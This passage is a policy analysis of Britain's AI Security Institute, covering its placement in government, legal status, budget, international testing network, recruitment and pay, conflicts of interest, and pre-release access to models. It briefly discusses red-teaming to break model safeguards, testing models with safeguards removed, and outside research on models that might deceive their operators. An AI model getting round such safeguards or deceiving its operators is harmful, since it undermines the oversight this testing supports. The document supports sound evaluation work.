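Burnham appeared before a parliamentary committee that day, warned that AI could outpace human control and called for a G20 agreement in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The newspaper also reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Few research units can get a warning to a prime minister so quickly. But a published letter suits only rare occasions, while an adviser based in Downing Street can raise smaller concerns every week.

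### When the host disappears

A unit inside a ministry has no separate existence to protect it if the ministry is abolished. Burnham's reorganisation of 22 July 2026 broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the centre of government. Much of the ministry's other work went to enlarged business and culture departments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026).

Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, described the result as technology policy scattered across government and found that experts' first reactions were divided. Koopman (2026), in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, reported that ministers admitted in September that parts of the old department had still not been reassigned. The institute did well by comparison, since it moved closer to the prime minister, but four months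 after the announcement the footer of its web pages still listed it under the abolished ministry.

The move has also made it less clear who scrutinises the institute. Each select committee in the House of Commons follows a department. The fullest recent parliamentary report on AI safety comes from the committee that follows the business department, but the institute now belongs to the Cabinet Office. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, works across both departments. This arrangement could make it easier for officials to avoid awkward questions.

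### Hosts compared

Other governments have placed their testers at very different distances from ministers.

| Country and body | Host | What this makes easy | What this makes hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AI Security Institute | Part of a ministry: DSIT until July 2026, now the Cabinet Office | Starting fast without a new law; reaching ministers and intelligence agencies | Keeping a settled remit, since ministers can move or rename it at will |
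| United States: CAISSI | NIST, the standards agency in the Department of Commerce | Writing technical guidance that industry already expects from NIST | Recruiting under federal rules; staying clear of trade policy |
| Japan: AI Safety Institute, since February 2024 | A secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, serving several ministries | Getting ministries to use the same guidance | Moving quickly when ministries disagree |
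| South Korea: AI Safety Institute, since November 2024 | ETRI, a state-funded electronics research institute | Drawing on existing engineers and laboratories | Reaching ministers and security agencies |
| Singapore: AI Safety Institute, since May 2024 | The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Publishing research and hiring academics | Getting companies or ministries to act on findings |
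| France: INESIA, since January 2025 | A network of four existing bodies, steered by the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | Using cybersecurity and measurement experts whom the state already employs | Setting priorities, since each member has its own |
| India: AI Safety Institute, announced January 2025 | A hub with partner institutions, under the IndiaAI Mission | Covering many languages and local uses | Building a critical mass of testers in one place |
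| European Union: AI Office, since 2024 | A part of the European Commission | Requiring answers from developers, with fines behind the request | Getting candid, informal help from companies that it may later fine |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute, since November 2024 | The innovation ministry, with research through CIFAR and the National Research Council | Funding academics quickly through bodies that already exist | Directing research that others carry out |
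| Australia: AI Safety Institute, since early 2026 | The industry department | Advising ministers and regulators from inside government | Building deep technical skill from a small base |

Closeness to ministers matters most when a test turns up something urgent. Staff in the Cabinet Office can ask the intelligence agencies whether criminals already use a technique, and can warn someone who is able to act that day. A university laboratory has to find a ministry willing to listen, but it can publish an embarrassing result without asking a minister's press office, and a change of government is less likely to change its research programme.

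A standards agency works more slowly. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Long consultation is how NIST gets companies to adopt its methods voluntarily. It suits a document that people will use for years, but it is too slow for a decision about a model that comes out next week.

The French and Indian networks are easy to announce because most of their staff already have jobs, but this is also their weakness. A cybersecurity agency will put its own incidents first, and a network in which nobody works full time on frontier models may produce little more than meetings.

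The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a different kind of host: a federally funded research and development centre, which a university or non-profit company runs under a long-term contract with a government department. The best-known example is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology manages. Such a laboratory could avoid the federal hiring and pay rules that bind CAISI, the testing centre at NIST. It would do the heavy technical work, and an expanded CAISI would oversee it.

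The plan has drawbacks, several of which the federation acknowledges. A sponsor must first show that no existing body meets the need. Setting up the cybersecurity centre that NIST already sponsors took 17 months, from the public notice in April 2013 to the contract in September 2014. After complaints about weak oversight of its laboratories, the Department of Energy tightened its control, and then drew complaints about micromanagement. The federation cites experts who think the best sponsors set the research objectives and let the laboratory decide how to meet them. This advice suits long research projects, but a department that needs a particular model tested within days will find it hard to follow.

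For a government starting from nothing, a ministry looks like the best first host. Britain had a working team within months, less time than a contractor-run laboratory would have needed to draft its notice. The case for more distance from the ministry grows once the body has staff and a reputation that a reshuffle could damage.

### What a statute would add

British ministers founded the AI Security Institute, narrowed its scope, renamed it and moved it without needing a vote in Parliament. An Act could list the institute's functions, so that ministers would have to amend the law to drop one. It could also protect the director from dismissal over an unwelcome finding, give the institute a right to publish, and set rules for sharing companies' secrets with other agencies and with allies.

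The institute's legal status and powers over companies are separate questions, although the British debate often treats them as one. Parliament could give the institute a secure legal existence and leave every test voluntary. It could also give a regulator the power to demand a model and keep the institute as that regulator's laboratory.

Giving a taskforce legal powers and independence has drawbacks. Legal definitions of a "frontier" model go out of date quickly. An independent public body needs its own board, accounts and lawyers, and its director may meet the prime minister less often. Companies that now let their engineers talk directly to the taskforce's engineers might send every exchange through their legal departments.

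Ministers have come close to legislating but backed away. In 2024 the new Labour government planned an AI bill that would have made the institute an "arm's length government body", eWeek reported. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, the minister, Feryal Clark, pointed to existing regulators. Baroness Lloyd did the same that October, in an answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament. In May 2026 another minister was asked in the Commons about reliance on voluntary commitments. According to Westminster Brief, the minister again pointed first to rules at the point of use, then to a new power to bring unregulated chatbots under the Crime and Policing Act 2026.

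Rules that apply only where a model is used do not cover a general-purpose model that nobody has released yet. No hospital or bank is using it, so no existing regulator has a reason to examine it.

Official language shifted a little in the autumn of 2026. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that in September the government declined to back a bill from the MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligent AI, but said it was exploring narrower measures on national security risks. In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", in a speech that opened with the factory inspectorate of 1833. The inspectorate was set up with four inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The institute, by contrast, has over a hundred experts but no law to enforce.

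The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, found that Britain had no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models or halt their deployment. The committee praised the institute's work and wanted its access to talent protected, but said that a government accountable to Parliament must decide what risks society should accept. Ministers normally have two months to answer such a report, so a reply is due in January 2027. For now, the institute still exists by ministerial decision, and companies work with it voluntarily.

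The American centre also has no basis in statute. In 2024 committees in both houses of Congress approved bills that would have written a testing centre at NIST into law, but neither bill passed before that Congress ended. This left the commerce secretary free to change the centre's name and remit in 2025. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

South Korea has gone further by providing for its AI safety institute in law, through the AI Basic Act, which has been in force since January 2026. A minister who wanted to reshape the institute would at least have to work within the Act.

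### What the money buys

Britain spends far more on testing than most governments. The AI Security Institute gives its funding as £66 million per financial year on a web page that predates its move. It also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing capacity and can award more than £15 million in research grants. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, ministers promised an additional £120 million in October 2026, along with £100 million for a separate laboratory that will use AI for biosecurity. If the £120 million covered three years, it would raise the institute's annual budget by about 60%.

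The table compares these sums with those for other testing bodies and with two reference figures. They cover different periods and tasks, so the comparison shows little more than orders of magnitude.

| Body | Money | Staff or scope |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year, before the £120 million promised in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations |
| CAISSI | Up to $10 million earmarked for fiscal 2026 | A small team inside NIST |
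| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | A ministry office and outside research |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million to establish it | A new unit in the industry department |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million from 2022 | University research on trust in technology, including the AI Safety Institute |
| EU AI Office | Part of the Commission's budget | More than 125 staff, covering the whole AI Act |
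| Vaccine Taskforce | £91 million in running costs up to 2022–23 | About 202 full-time staff |
| Software Engineering Institute, a US defence research centre | About $130 million a year | About 700 staff |

Dividing £66 million by 100 technical staff gives as much as £660,000 each. Salaries explain only part of that, because the money also has to pay for other staff, outside contractors and computing. The Software Engineering Institute has a budget of less than $190,000 a head. Testing frontier models is expensive because experts are scarce and every experiment uses a lot of computing power.

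Testing models costs much less than building them. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that creating an industry-scale model from scratch can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, while experiments on existing models need a few million dollars of computing a year. It estimates that a prototype laboratory with dozens of researchers might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. On those figures, Britain's £66 million is enough for a serious testing institute but not for a national rival to the leading American models, which some advisers wanted in 2022.

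NIST's wider AI research can support its testing centre. Granted AI, a website for people seeking research grants, reports $45 million for this research, within a NIST research budget of $1.249 billion. The centre may not be able to use that money when a new model arrives, because NIST's other laboratories have their own programmes.

A government should also consider how long the funding will last. The British institute says it has long-term funding commitments, which let it offer people careers and plan studies that take years. A one-off grant can pay for a launch and initial tests, but skilled staff will start looking for other jobs well before the money runs out.

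### What a state without a frontier developer can do

Most governments will never host a company that builds frontier models, and Britain is only a partial exception. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that American and Chinese firms, which are beyond the reach of British law, develop most of the leading models. A smaller state therefore faces Britain's problem more severely and has less money to deal with it.

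The obvious first step is to borrow existing tools. Britain's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for running tests, and in June 2026 it also released parts of the engineering systems behind its evaluations. A ministry with five good engineers can use these within weeks, and its results will be easier to compare with British ones.

Such a team can also learn a lot from open-weight models, which it can test without any company's permission. In the summer of 2026, the institute compared the cyberattack skills of leading open-weight and closed models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government that can test only downloadable models therefore sees roughly what the best closed models could do half a year earlier, at least in this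 field. That is too late to warn anyone about a closed model's launch, but early enough to prepare hospitals and power companies for attackers who can download the open models.

States can also pool money. The Alignment Project, which the British institute runs, funds research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. By February 2026 it had over £27 million for some 60 projects, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that. A smaller country can join such a fund for much less than the cost of a laboratory, but it should ask who chooses the projects, because the institute also tests OpenAI's models.

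Specialising may be the best use of a small budget. American developers have strong commercial reasons to make their safeguards work in English, but weaker reasons to make them work in Malay or Kiswahili. A team that knows a language, a legal system or a local industry can find faults that a larger institute in London would miss, and exchange those findings for help with cyber or biological testing.

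Some Australians want to go well beyond that. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an opinion piece in Pearls and Irritations, argues that at most A$100 million a year could make Australia a leader in a growing industry. British MPs also hope to export assurance, the independent checking of AI systems. Both hopes depend on foreign companies paying for checks that no law requires of them, and neither country has yet shown that they will. A modest institute that can advise its own regulators is easier to justify. In May 2026 the Australian institute agreed to work with its British counterpart on evaluation practice and to share research findings, which costs very little.

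### The international network

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to link their institutes. The US departments of Commerce and State hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco that November. Its founding members, which did not include China, were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

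By February 2026 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the British and American bodies had both dropped "safety" from their own names. The new title also describes what the members can still agree about, since accurate measurements are useful both to governments that want to regulate AI and to those that want to prevent regulation.

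The network's joint tests have grown more ambitious. In the first, in November 2024, experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. A second exercise tested models in ten languages. The third, which the AI Security Institute described in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity.

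These exercises are at least as much about testing methods as about the models. Laboratories can get different scores from the same model if they give it different tools or a different number of attempts. The British institute showed in 2026 that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changed its measured ability and how fast the frontier seemed to be advancing. Two governments that set different limits could therefore disagree about a danger because only one of them had seen it. In February 2026 the network published a list of practices its members agreed on and questions they had not settled, and it met again in Seoul that July to continue the work.

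Pairs of institutes have done more work on unreleased models than the whole network has. A company may well be willing to show an unreleased model to two institutes but not to ten. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together, share access to them and exchange staff. Late that year they tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which trailed the leading closed American models on cyber skills. Britain also issued a joint statement on AI security with Germany in June 2026.

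The network has no power over developers, and its members do not have to act on each other's findings. Its second exercise covered ten languages, including Kiswahili. If such a test shows that a model's safeguards fail in Kiswahili, Kenyan officials still have to persuade a company in California to fix them. Members also want different things from the results. The EU's AI Office can use them to enforce European law against an American company, while CAISI's remit includes resisting foreign rules that burden American technology.

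## Finding and keeping the experts

Ian Hogarth had less than five months before the November 2023 summit to build a team that could test frontier models. He started with one researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years' experience of frontier AI and had paused a PhD that April to join DSIT.

### Counting expertise

Hogarth measured the Frontier AI Taskforce's progress by adding up its researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. After 11 weeks the taskforce reported a total of more than 50 years. Seven weeks later it reported 150 and said it had tripled the capacity of its research team.

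A high total shows that a team has some experienced people, but not much else. Ten researchers with five years each total 50 years, and so do fifty with one year each. A professor who joins for one day a week can add twenty years, and Hogarth did not explain how he counted part-timers. Ten years spent making models bigger count as much as ten years spent looking for their faults. The total also doesn't measure how long anyone will stay.

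By May 2024 Hogarth was using a simpler measure, the number of technical researchers. He reported more than 30 in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and the number of technical staff has since passed 100. The AI Safety Institute's recruitment notice *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations* put the total staff at around 250, so researchers and engineers are probably a minority. The others negotiate with companies, brief ministers and keep the computers secure.

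### Hiring without open competition

British civil servants normally get their jobs through "fair and open competition", which protects applicants from favouritism but takes months. The institute's candidates were used to hiring at AI companies, which normally takes a week from application to first day at work, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

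The Commission regulates civil service recruitment and can legally exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the service justify it. In 2024 the institute asked for help, and DSIT argued that the team had to work quickly towards an urgent goal and needed skills that could not be found elsewhere in government. The Commission responded with a pilot of "Class Approvals". It approved in advance a type of job and a way of assessing candidates, which included technical and behavioural interviews. The institute could then appoint a small number of people without seeking approval for each one, and in return it reported regularly on whom it had hired. The Commission was satisfied, raised the number of people DSIT could appoint this way, and has since offered the scheme to other organisations.

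The Civil Service Commission also publishes the names of the best-paid recruits. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 from the institute, all on 24-month temporary appointments. They include the heads of testing and alignment, but also several engineers, who presumably qualify through their pay. The institute hired these people directly, while every other body on the list used the exemption for secondments, in which people keep their old employer. The competition regulator, for example, brought in lawyers this way.

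The institute notified the Commission of its heads of testing and alignment within five days of each other in April 2025, so those two years will run out for both at about the same time in spring 2027. Unless it has already moved them to other terms, the institute will then have to hold competitions, find another exemption or lose them both.

Security vetting makes the short contracts more awkward. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but according to its *Careers* page, the ordinary levels of national security clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. The highest level usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from California on a 24-month contract could become eligible for clearance just as the contract ends. Many technical jobs need no clearance, but the intelligence agencies'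 knowledge would be most useful to testers working on weapons and cyberattacks.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical people into government despite the lower pay. They cite an account by the Commission, which helped design the scheme. The Commission did not publish how long hiring now takes or how many recruits stay. Still, the institute grew from one researcher to more than 100 technical staff in three years, which is hard to explain if the hiring process was failing.

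Recruiting through personal networks makes fairness harder to guarantee. Frontier AI is a small field where many people know each other, and Hogarth thanked researchers who had been urging their own networks to join. A team that recruits this way can easily end up with people who share the same worries about AI. The institute reduces this risk by advertising its posts and setting technical tests, though it has labelled at least some of the contracts "not fair and open", as civil service practice requires.

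### Part-timers, partners and California

Full-time recruits arrived too slowly for the summit, so the taskforce also borrowed people from universities. Yarin Gal became research director while remaining an associate professor at Oxford. David Krueger, who led a research group at Cambridge, helped to plan the research programme. Part-time academics help a new body because their reputations attract others. But they also have students and lectures to attend to, which leaves them less time to test a model that arrives in the middle of term.

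Outside organisations supplied the taskforce with whole teams. By the end of October 2023 it had 11 partners, including Trail of Bits for cybersecurity, Gryphon Scientific for biosecurity, and Apollo Research for models that might deceive their operators. Hogarth could not have hired specialists in all these fields in 18 weeks. In 2024 ministers also made an agreement with Canada that allowed secondments between the two countries' institutes.

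They also announced an office in San Francisco, so that people could work for the British government without leaving the city where many of the developers are based. The idea was sensible, but the office may not have become a major source of staff. By 2026 the institute was offering recruits desks in London or in government offices in six other British towns and cities, and did not list San Francisco as an option.

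### What a senior researcher gives up

Hogarth said in October 2023, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." The AI Security Institute does pay its technical staff far more than their civil service grades would allow, by adding a "technical allowance" to an ordinary salary. Its September 2026 advert for the *Misuse Red Team*, whose members try to break models' safeguards, gives the figures. The last column below applies the employer's pension rate of 28.97%, which the institute pays on the base salary only.

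| Level | Total salary | Base salary within it | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £11,545 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £13,719 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £17,851 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £21,613 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £21,613 |

A researcher at the top of the scale therefore costs the institute about £167,000 a year in salary and pension. Industry pay is harder to estimate, because AI companies pay senior people partly in shares, whose value can change quickly. If a company offered the same researcher a package worth £300,000 a year, choosing the institute would cost the researcher about £133,000 a year, or £267,000 over a 24-month contract. The £300,000 figure is illustrative and would be low for the most sought-after people.

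The institute could afford to close some of that gap. Matching the offer for 20 senior researchers would take about £2.7 million a year, or 4% of its £66 million budget. Justifying the salaries within government would be harder. A researcher on £300,000 would earn far more than the official who would run AI policy for the whole ministry, whose maximum salary was £174,000 (Dunton, 2026, *DSIT offers £174k for AI and emerging tech DG*). Ministers would have to defend the difference to Parliament and to other civil servants. Under the existing pay scale, the deputy director in charge of the institute's recruitment and operations could already earn no more than £117,800, less than a level 6 engineer.

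Pay has also stood still. In a 2024 advert, the AI Safety Institute offered up to £135,000 at level 6, and the maximum was the same in September 2026. The base salary within that sum had risen by £5,835, but the allowance had fallen by the same amount, so a researcher gained a little in pension and nothing in take-home pay. Over those two years, prices rose and AI companies competed harder for the same people.

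Instead of money, the institute offers researchers early access to several companies' models, plenty of computing power, and freedom to do research without having to sell a product. No single company can offer such access, since a developer's staff rarely see a rival's unreleased models. This access may be the institute's best recruiting argument, but it depends on the companies continuing to share their models.

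### The advisory board

In September 2023 the taskforce named seven members of its advisory board:

- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal;
- Paul Christiano, a specialist in AI alignment who had worked at OpenAI;
- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency;
- Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser;
- Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security and a former venture capitalist;
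- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges;
- Matt Clifford, the vice-chair, who had co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First and was helping to organise the summit.

The mix of AI researchers and security officials suited a body that tests models for dangers. A computer scientist can measure whether a model writes working attack code, but GCHQ is more likely to know whether criminals can already write such code without help, in which case the model adds little to the threat. Having GCHQ's director on the board also made it easier to arrange secret briefings and secondments.

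The board was poorly suited to the taskforce's other official jobs. Ministers were still telling Parliament that month that the taskforce would put frontier models into public services, but Stokes-Lampard was the only member who worked in a public service. Nobody represented the employees who would have to use the systems, or the people whom automated decisions might harm. Small firms were represented only indirectly, by Clifford and van Someren, who had invested in start-ups. No member was a social scientist, although the taskforce planned to study manipulation and other effects on society.

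Campaigners had a similar complaint about the summit. In an open letter just before it began, the Trades Union Congress and more than 100 other signatories said the event marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. The letter was about the guest list at Bletchley Park, but the same groups were missing from the taskforce, which had helped to prepare the summit.

Hogarth filled some of the gaps by hiring staff. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics, joined in October 2023 to work on social harms. In February 2024 the institute recruited Chris Summerfield, an Oxford cognitive scientist, and Geoffrey Irving of Google DeepMind. Two of the 15 well-paid appointments in 2025 were for research on society, one on its resilience and the other on how AI affects it.

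These people could improve an experiment, but they were less well placed than a board member to question whether the institute was studying the right thing. In 2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page still described the board as leaders in national security and machine learning. A union official would have little to add to a test for biological weapons, but if ministers widen the remit again, they will need to change the board too.

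### Conflicts of interest

Most people who understand frontier models have worked for or invested in a company that builds them, or hope to. A government that ruled them all out would have hardly anyone to hire, so it has to manage their conflicts of interest, and every way of doing so has drawbacks.

The chair's personal shares in AI companies were the simplest conflict of interest to resolve, because Hogarth agreed to sell them. Selling removes the direct incentive to go easy on a company and costs the taxpayer nothing, but the investor gives up future gains and may have to sell private shares at a bad time. Other candidates may refuse those terms, especially if their money is in a fund whose holdings they cannot sell on their own.

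Staff who come from the companies are a more common problem. Jade Leung joined from OpenAI, and Irving had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind. The red team's advert mentions colleagues from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, and the team shares its findings with the same three companies. An engineer who helped build a safeguard knows where to look for its weak points, but may also be reluctant to embarrass former colleagues, or may still own shares in the company. The institute can require such staff to sell their shares and stay out of judgements about their old employer's models. But if two people in a team of six have to stand aside, the team loses a third of its members for that test, including the people who know the system best.

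The conflict can be sharper when staff are about to leave. A tester on a 24-month contract will probably start looking for another job during the second year, and the most likely employers are the companies whose models the tester is examining. The government addresses this through the *Business Appointment Rules for Crown Servants*, which apply to senior civil servants for two years after they leave and normally to more junior staff for one year. Below the very top grades, leavers have to apply for permission only in certain circumstances, such as when they have had official dealings with the new employer in the past two years or have seen its competitors' commercial secrets. Anyone who has tested several companies' unreleased models would meet both conditions.

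The department can then approve the job, restrict the kind of work the leaver does there, ban lobbying or impose a waiting period. It must also tell the new employer about any conditions. The government may choose to pay the leaver during the wait, and six months at the top of the institute's scale would cost £72,500 in salary alone. If it does not pay, the researcher bears the loss, and others will consider that before they apply.

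Civil Service World's *Revolving-doors shakeup* quotes Pat McFadden, the minister who reformed Britain's revolving-door system in 2025, as saying that it "is too slow and puts people off government roles". In America the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, abolished its own extra clearance rule for former staff in September 2026. The FTC's *Rules of Practice* (2026) says the rule had made it harder to hire economists and technologists, who did not face similar restrictions at other agencies, and was redundant because other laws cover the same conduct. The FTC's experience suggests that a testing body should avoid much stricter rules for departing staff than similar agencies have, unless it offers something in return, such as pay during a waiting period.

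British enforcement has been weak as well as slow. The Business Appointment Rules date from 1975, but the Civil Service Commission did not publish the first audit of how departments apply them below the most senior levels until September 2026. Allott (2026) reported in *Cabinet Office 'should explore sanctions' for breaches of Business Appointment Rules* that another watchdog wanted ministers to consider penalties for people who ignore the rules.

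Advisers and partners need different conflict-of-interest rules from staff because they keep their outside jobs. Christiano had co-founded the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team, ARC Evals, was one of the taskforce's first partners. ARC Evals had also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on testing their models before release. These ties were public, and few other organisations in 2023 had done such work. The usual remedy is to publish every adviser's interests and ask the adviser to leave the room when one comes up. A partner's contract can forbid it to test the same model for both the government and the developer. But on a board of seven, two absences can remove most of the technical knowledge from a discussion, and a strict contract may leave nobody qualified to do the test.

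### Borrowing experts in America

The United States relies more on people who already work for the government. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. Its first members came from the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency; the Department of Energy and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency; and the National Institutes of Health.

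The testing centre at NIST convenes the group and runs the evaluations. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, evaluators from across government may take part in the tests and regularly give feedback through TRAINS, and some of the work can take place in classified settings. By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST did not report how many used borrowed specialists.

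Borrowing experts works best when their knowledge is rare, secret and seldom needed. An evaluator needs a weapons scientist for a few days to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a nuclear weapon. A standards agency that hired a weapons scientist could not keep them busy all year, and they would gradually lose touch with the field. A scientist at a national laboratory already has clearance, secure computers and colleagues who can check their judgement. Pay is also less of an obstacle because nobody has to change jobs.

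A taskforce needs permanent staff for the daily work of writing the testing software, rerunning the tests when a new version of a model arrives, and remembering why last year's results looked strange. Borrowed experts still answer to their own agencies, which may call them back when the taskforce needs them most. If criminals started using a new model for a wave of cyberattacks, the cybersecurity agency and the taskforce would need the same specialists at the same time.

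A network of agencies that lend experts also needs stable leadership at its centre. Chris Fall was CAISI's director in May 2026, but ABC News reported that by November the centre had no permanent leader. The specialists in other agencies kept their jobs but had no permanent counterpart at NIST to decide which models to test and what to ask. A larger permanent staff like Britain's looks better for a government that can afford one. That government could still copy TRAINS for the few subjects, such as nuclear weapons, in which almost every expert already works for the state.

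### Signs that a team is in trouble

A growing team always has vacancies, so a long list of them is not necessarily a bad sign. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute had only eight listings, several of them general invitations to express interest. One of these was for research directors, who are harder to do without. An institute can work around a missing engineer for a few months, but without a research director it is unsure which experiments to run and has more trouble attracting good engineers.

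The same applies to departures. When Rajkumar left the civil service in August 2024, as UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) reported, the institute had more than 30 other researchers. Had he left 14 months earlier, DSIT would have lost all its frontier expertise in a day. Departures become dangerous when several people with the same knowledge go at once, and the institute's top team has come close to that. In March 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Team* page showed five leaders. By the end of November 2026 at least four of them had left the posts they held then:

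- Ollie Ilott, the director, moved up to run AI policy at DSIT in August 2025 and now leads the adoption taskforce.
- Jade Leung gave up her full-time job as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office cited personal circumstances and kept her as vice-chair, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.
- Geoffrey Irving, who had become chief scientist, was "former" chief scientist on the institute's careers page by November.
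- Yarin Gal, the Oxford academic, was a "former" research director on the same page.

This is a large loss of technical leadership, although two of the four still work for the government. Leung and Irving both left in the second half of 2026. The institute had prepared for some of it by advertising earlier in the year for a chief research officer, who would lead it jointly with the director and make the main research decisions. In its *Chief Research Officer* notice, the AI Security Institute asked for a significant body of original work in frontier AI. If that post stays empty for long, the institute will be short of people who can argue with a company's chief scientist on equal terms.

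The director's job was also unsettled for about a year. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, who came from GCHQ, had temporarily succeeded Ilott. In August 2026 the government appointed Henry de Zoete, a technology adviser and start-up founder who had helped to set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). An interim director can keep tests running but will find it harder to promise recruits what their jobs will look like in two years. The institute kept publishing and testing under Beaumont, which suggests that its teams did not depend on one person.

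Dependence on contractors is the hardest sign to see from outside, because the published results look the same whether staff or contractors produced them. In 2023 the taskforce had little choice but to rely on outside partners, and Hogarth was open about who they were. A mature institute's own staff should be able to repeat a contractor's evaluation on the next model without help. If they cannot, the government still depends on outside expertise, perhaps from a firm that also works for the developers, and will have to start again when the contract ends.

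## Getting hold of models before release

A company that gives a government early access to a model may provide little more than a login to the product a few days before public release. Or it may go further, switching off the safeguards and explaining how it trained the model. Testers can conclude far more with this fuller access, but neither the British nor the American testing body can require companies to provide it.

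### Levels of access

| What the tester gets | What the tester can conclude | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The public product, from launch day | How the model treats ordinary users, and how hard it is to get round the safeguards | Whether a model that refuses to help could have done so |
| An early version, before launch | Roughly what the model will be able to do, while the company can still change it | Whether the final version will behave the same way |
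| A version with safeguards reduced or removed | What the model could do for someone who had defeated its safeguards | How many people could get that far |
| Internal information about training and safeguards | Why the results look as they do, and whether the tests were fair | Whether the company has left anything out |

Testers looking for dangerous abilities most need the version without safeguards. Suppose they ask the public product 100 questions about making a pathogen more dangerous, and it refuses 97. They learn something about its refusals but almost nothing about how well it could answer. The public product could give these same results whether the model without safeguards answers 70 of the questions well or only five. If it answers 70, the safeguards matter a great deal, and the testers should find out how long they hold against a determined attacker. If it answers five, the safeguards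 hardly matter for this particular danger.

Developers give government testers versions of their models with fewer safeguards, and NIST says this happens often at its own testing centre. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on models for general release.

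Developers often keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before launch, so the early version that testers receive may differ from the one released. This matters little if the early version was nowhere near dangerous. If it was close, the testers need to repeat the important tests on the final version, and the developer has to leave time for that.

Internal information from developers helps testers interpret results. A model trained on the test questions may score well from memory, and only the developer can check the training data properly. Testers who know how a safeguard works can also go straight to its likely weak points. The AI Security Institute credited Anthropic and OpenAI with giving it this kind of help, including details of their safeguards and tools that neither company had made public.

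Nobody has settled how much access a tester should expect. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites the EU's code of practice for AI developers, which calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators without defining it. RUSI also warns against treating early access as a mark of quality. Companies accept that many of their pre-release tests are harmless stand-ins for the real danger, and that a model's test score is not the same as its usefulness in an actual attack.

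### From a promise to written agreements

In June 2023, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models. But "priority" access could begin after launch, and the companies did not say which versions they would share, or for how long. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, a larger group of companies and governments backed testing both before and after release. Like the June promise, this was not legally binding.

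By February 2024 the AI Security Institute had reported starting pre-deployment testing. But in April Politico reported that the institute had been unable to test most of the leading new models before release. Google DeepMind had allowed something close to pre-release testing, while OpenAI and Meta had not yet shared the models they were about to launch. Both reports can be true, since the institute could begin testing with access from only one company.

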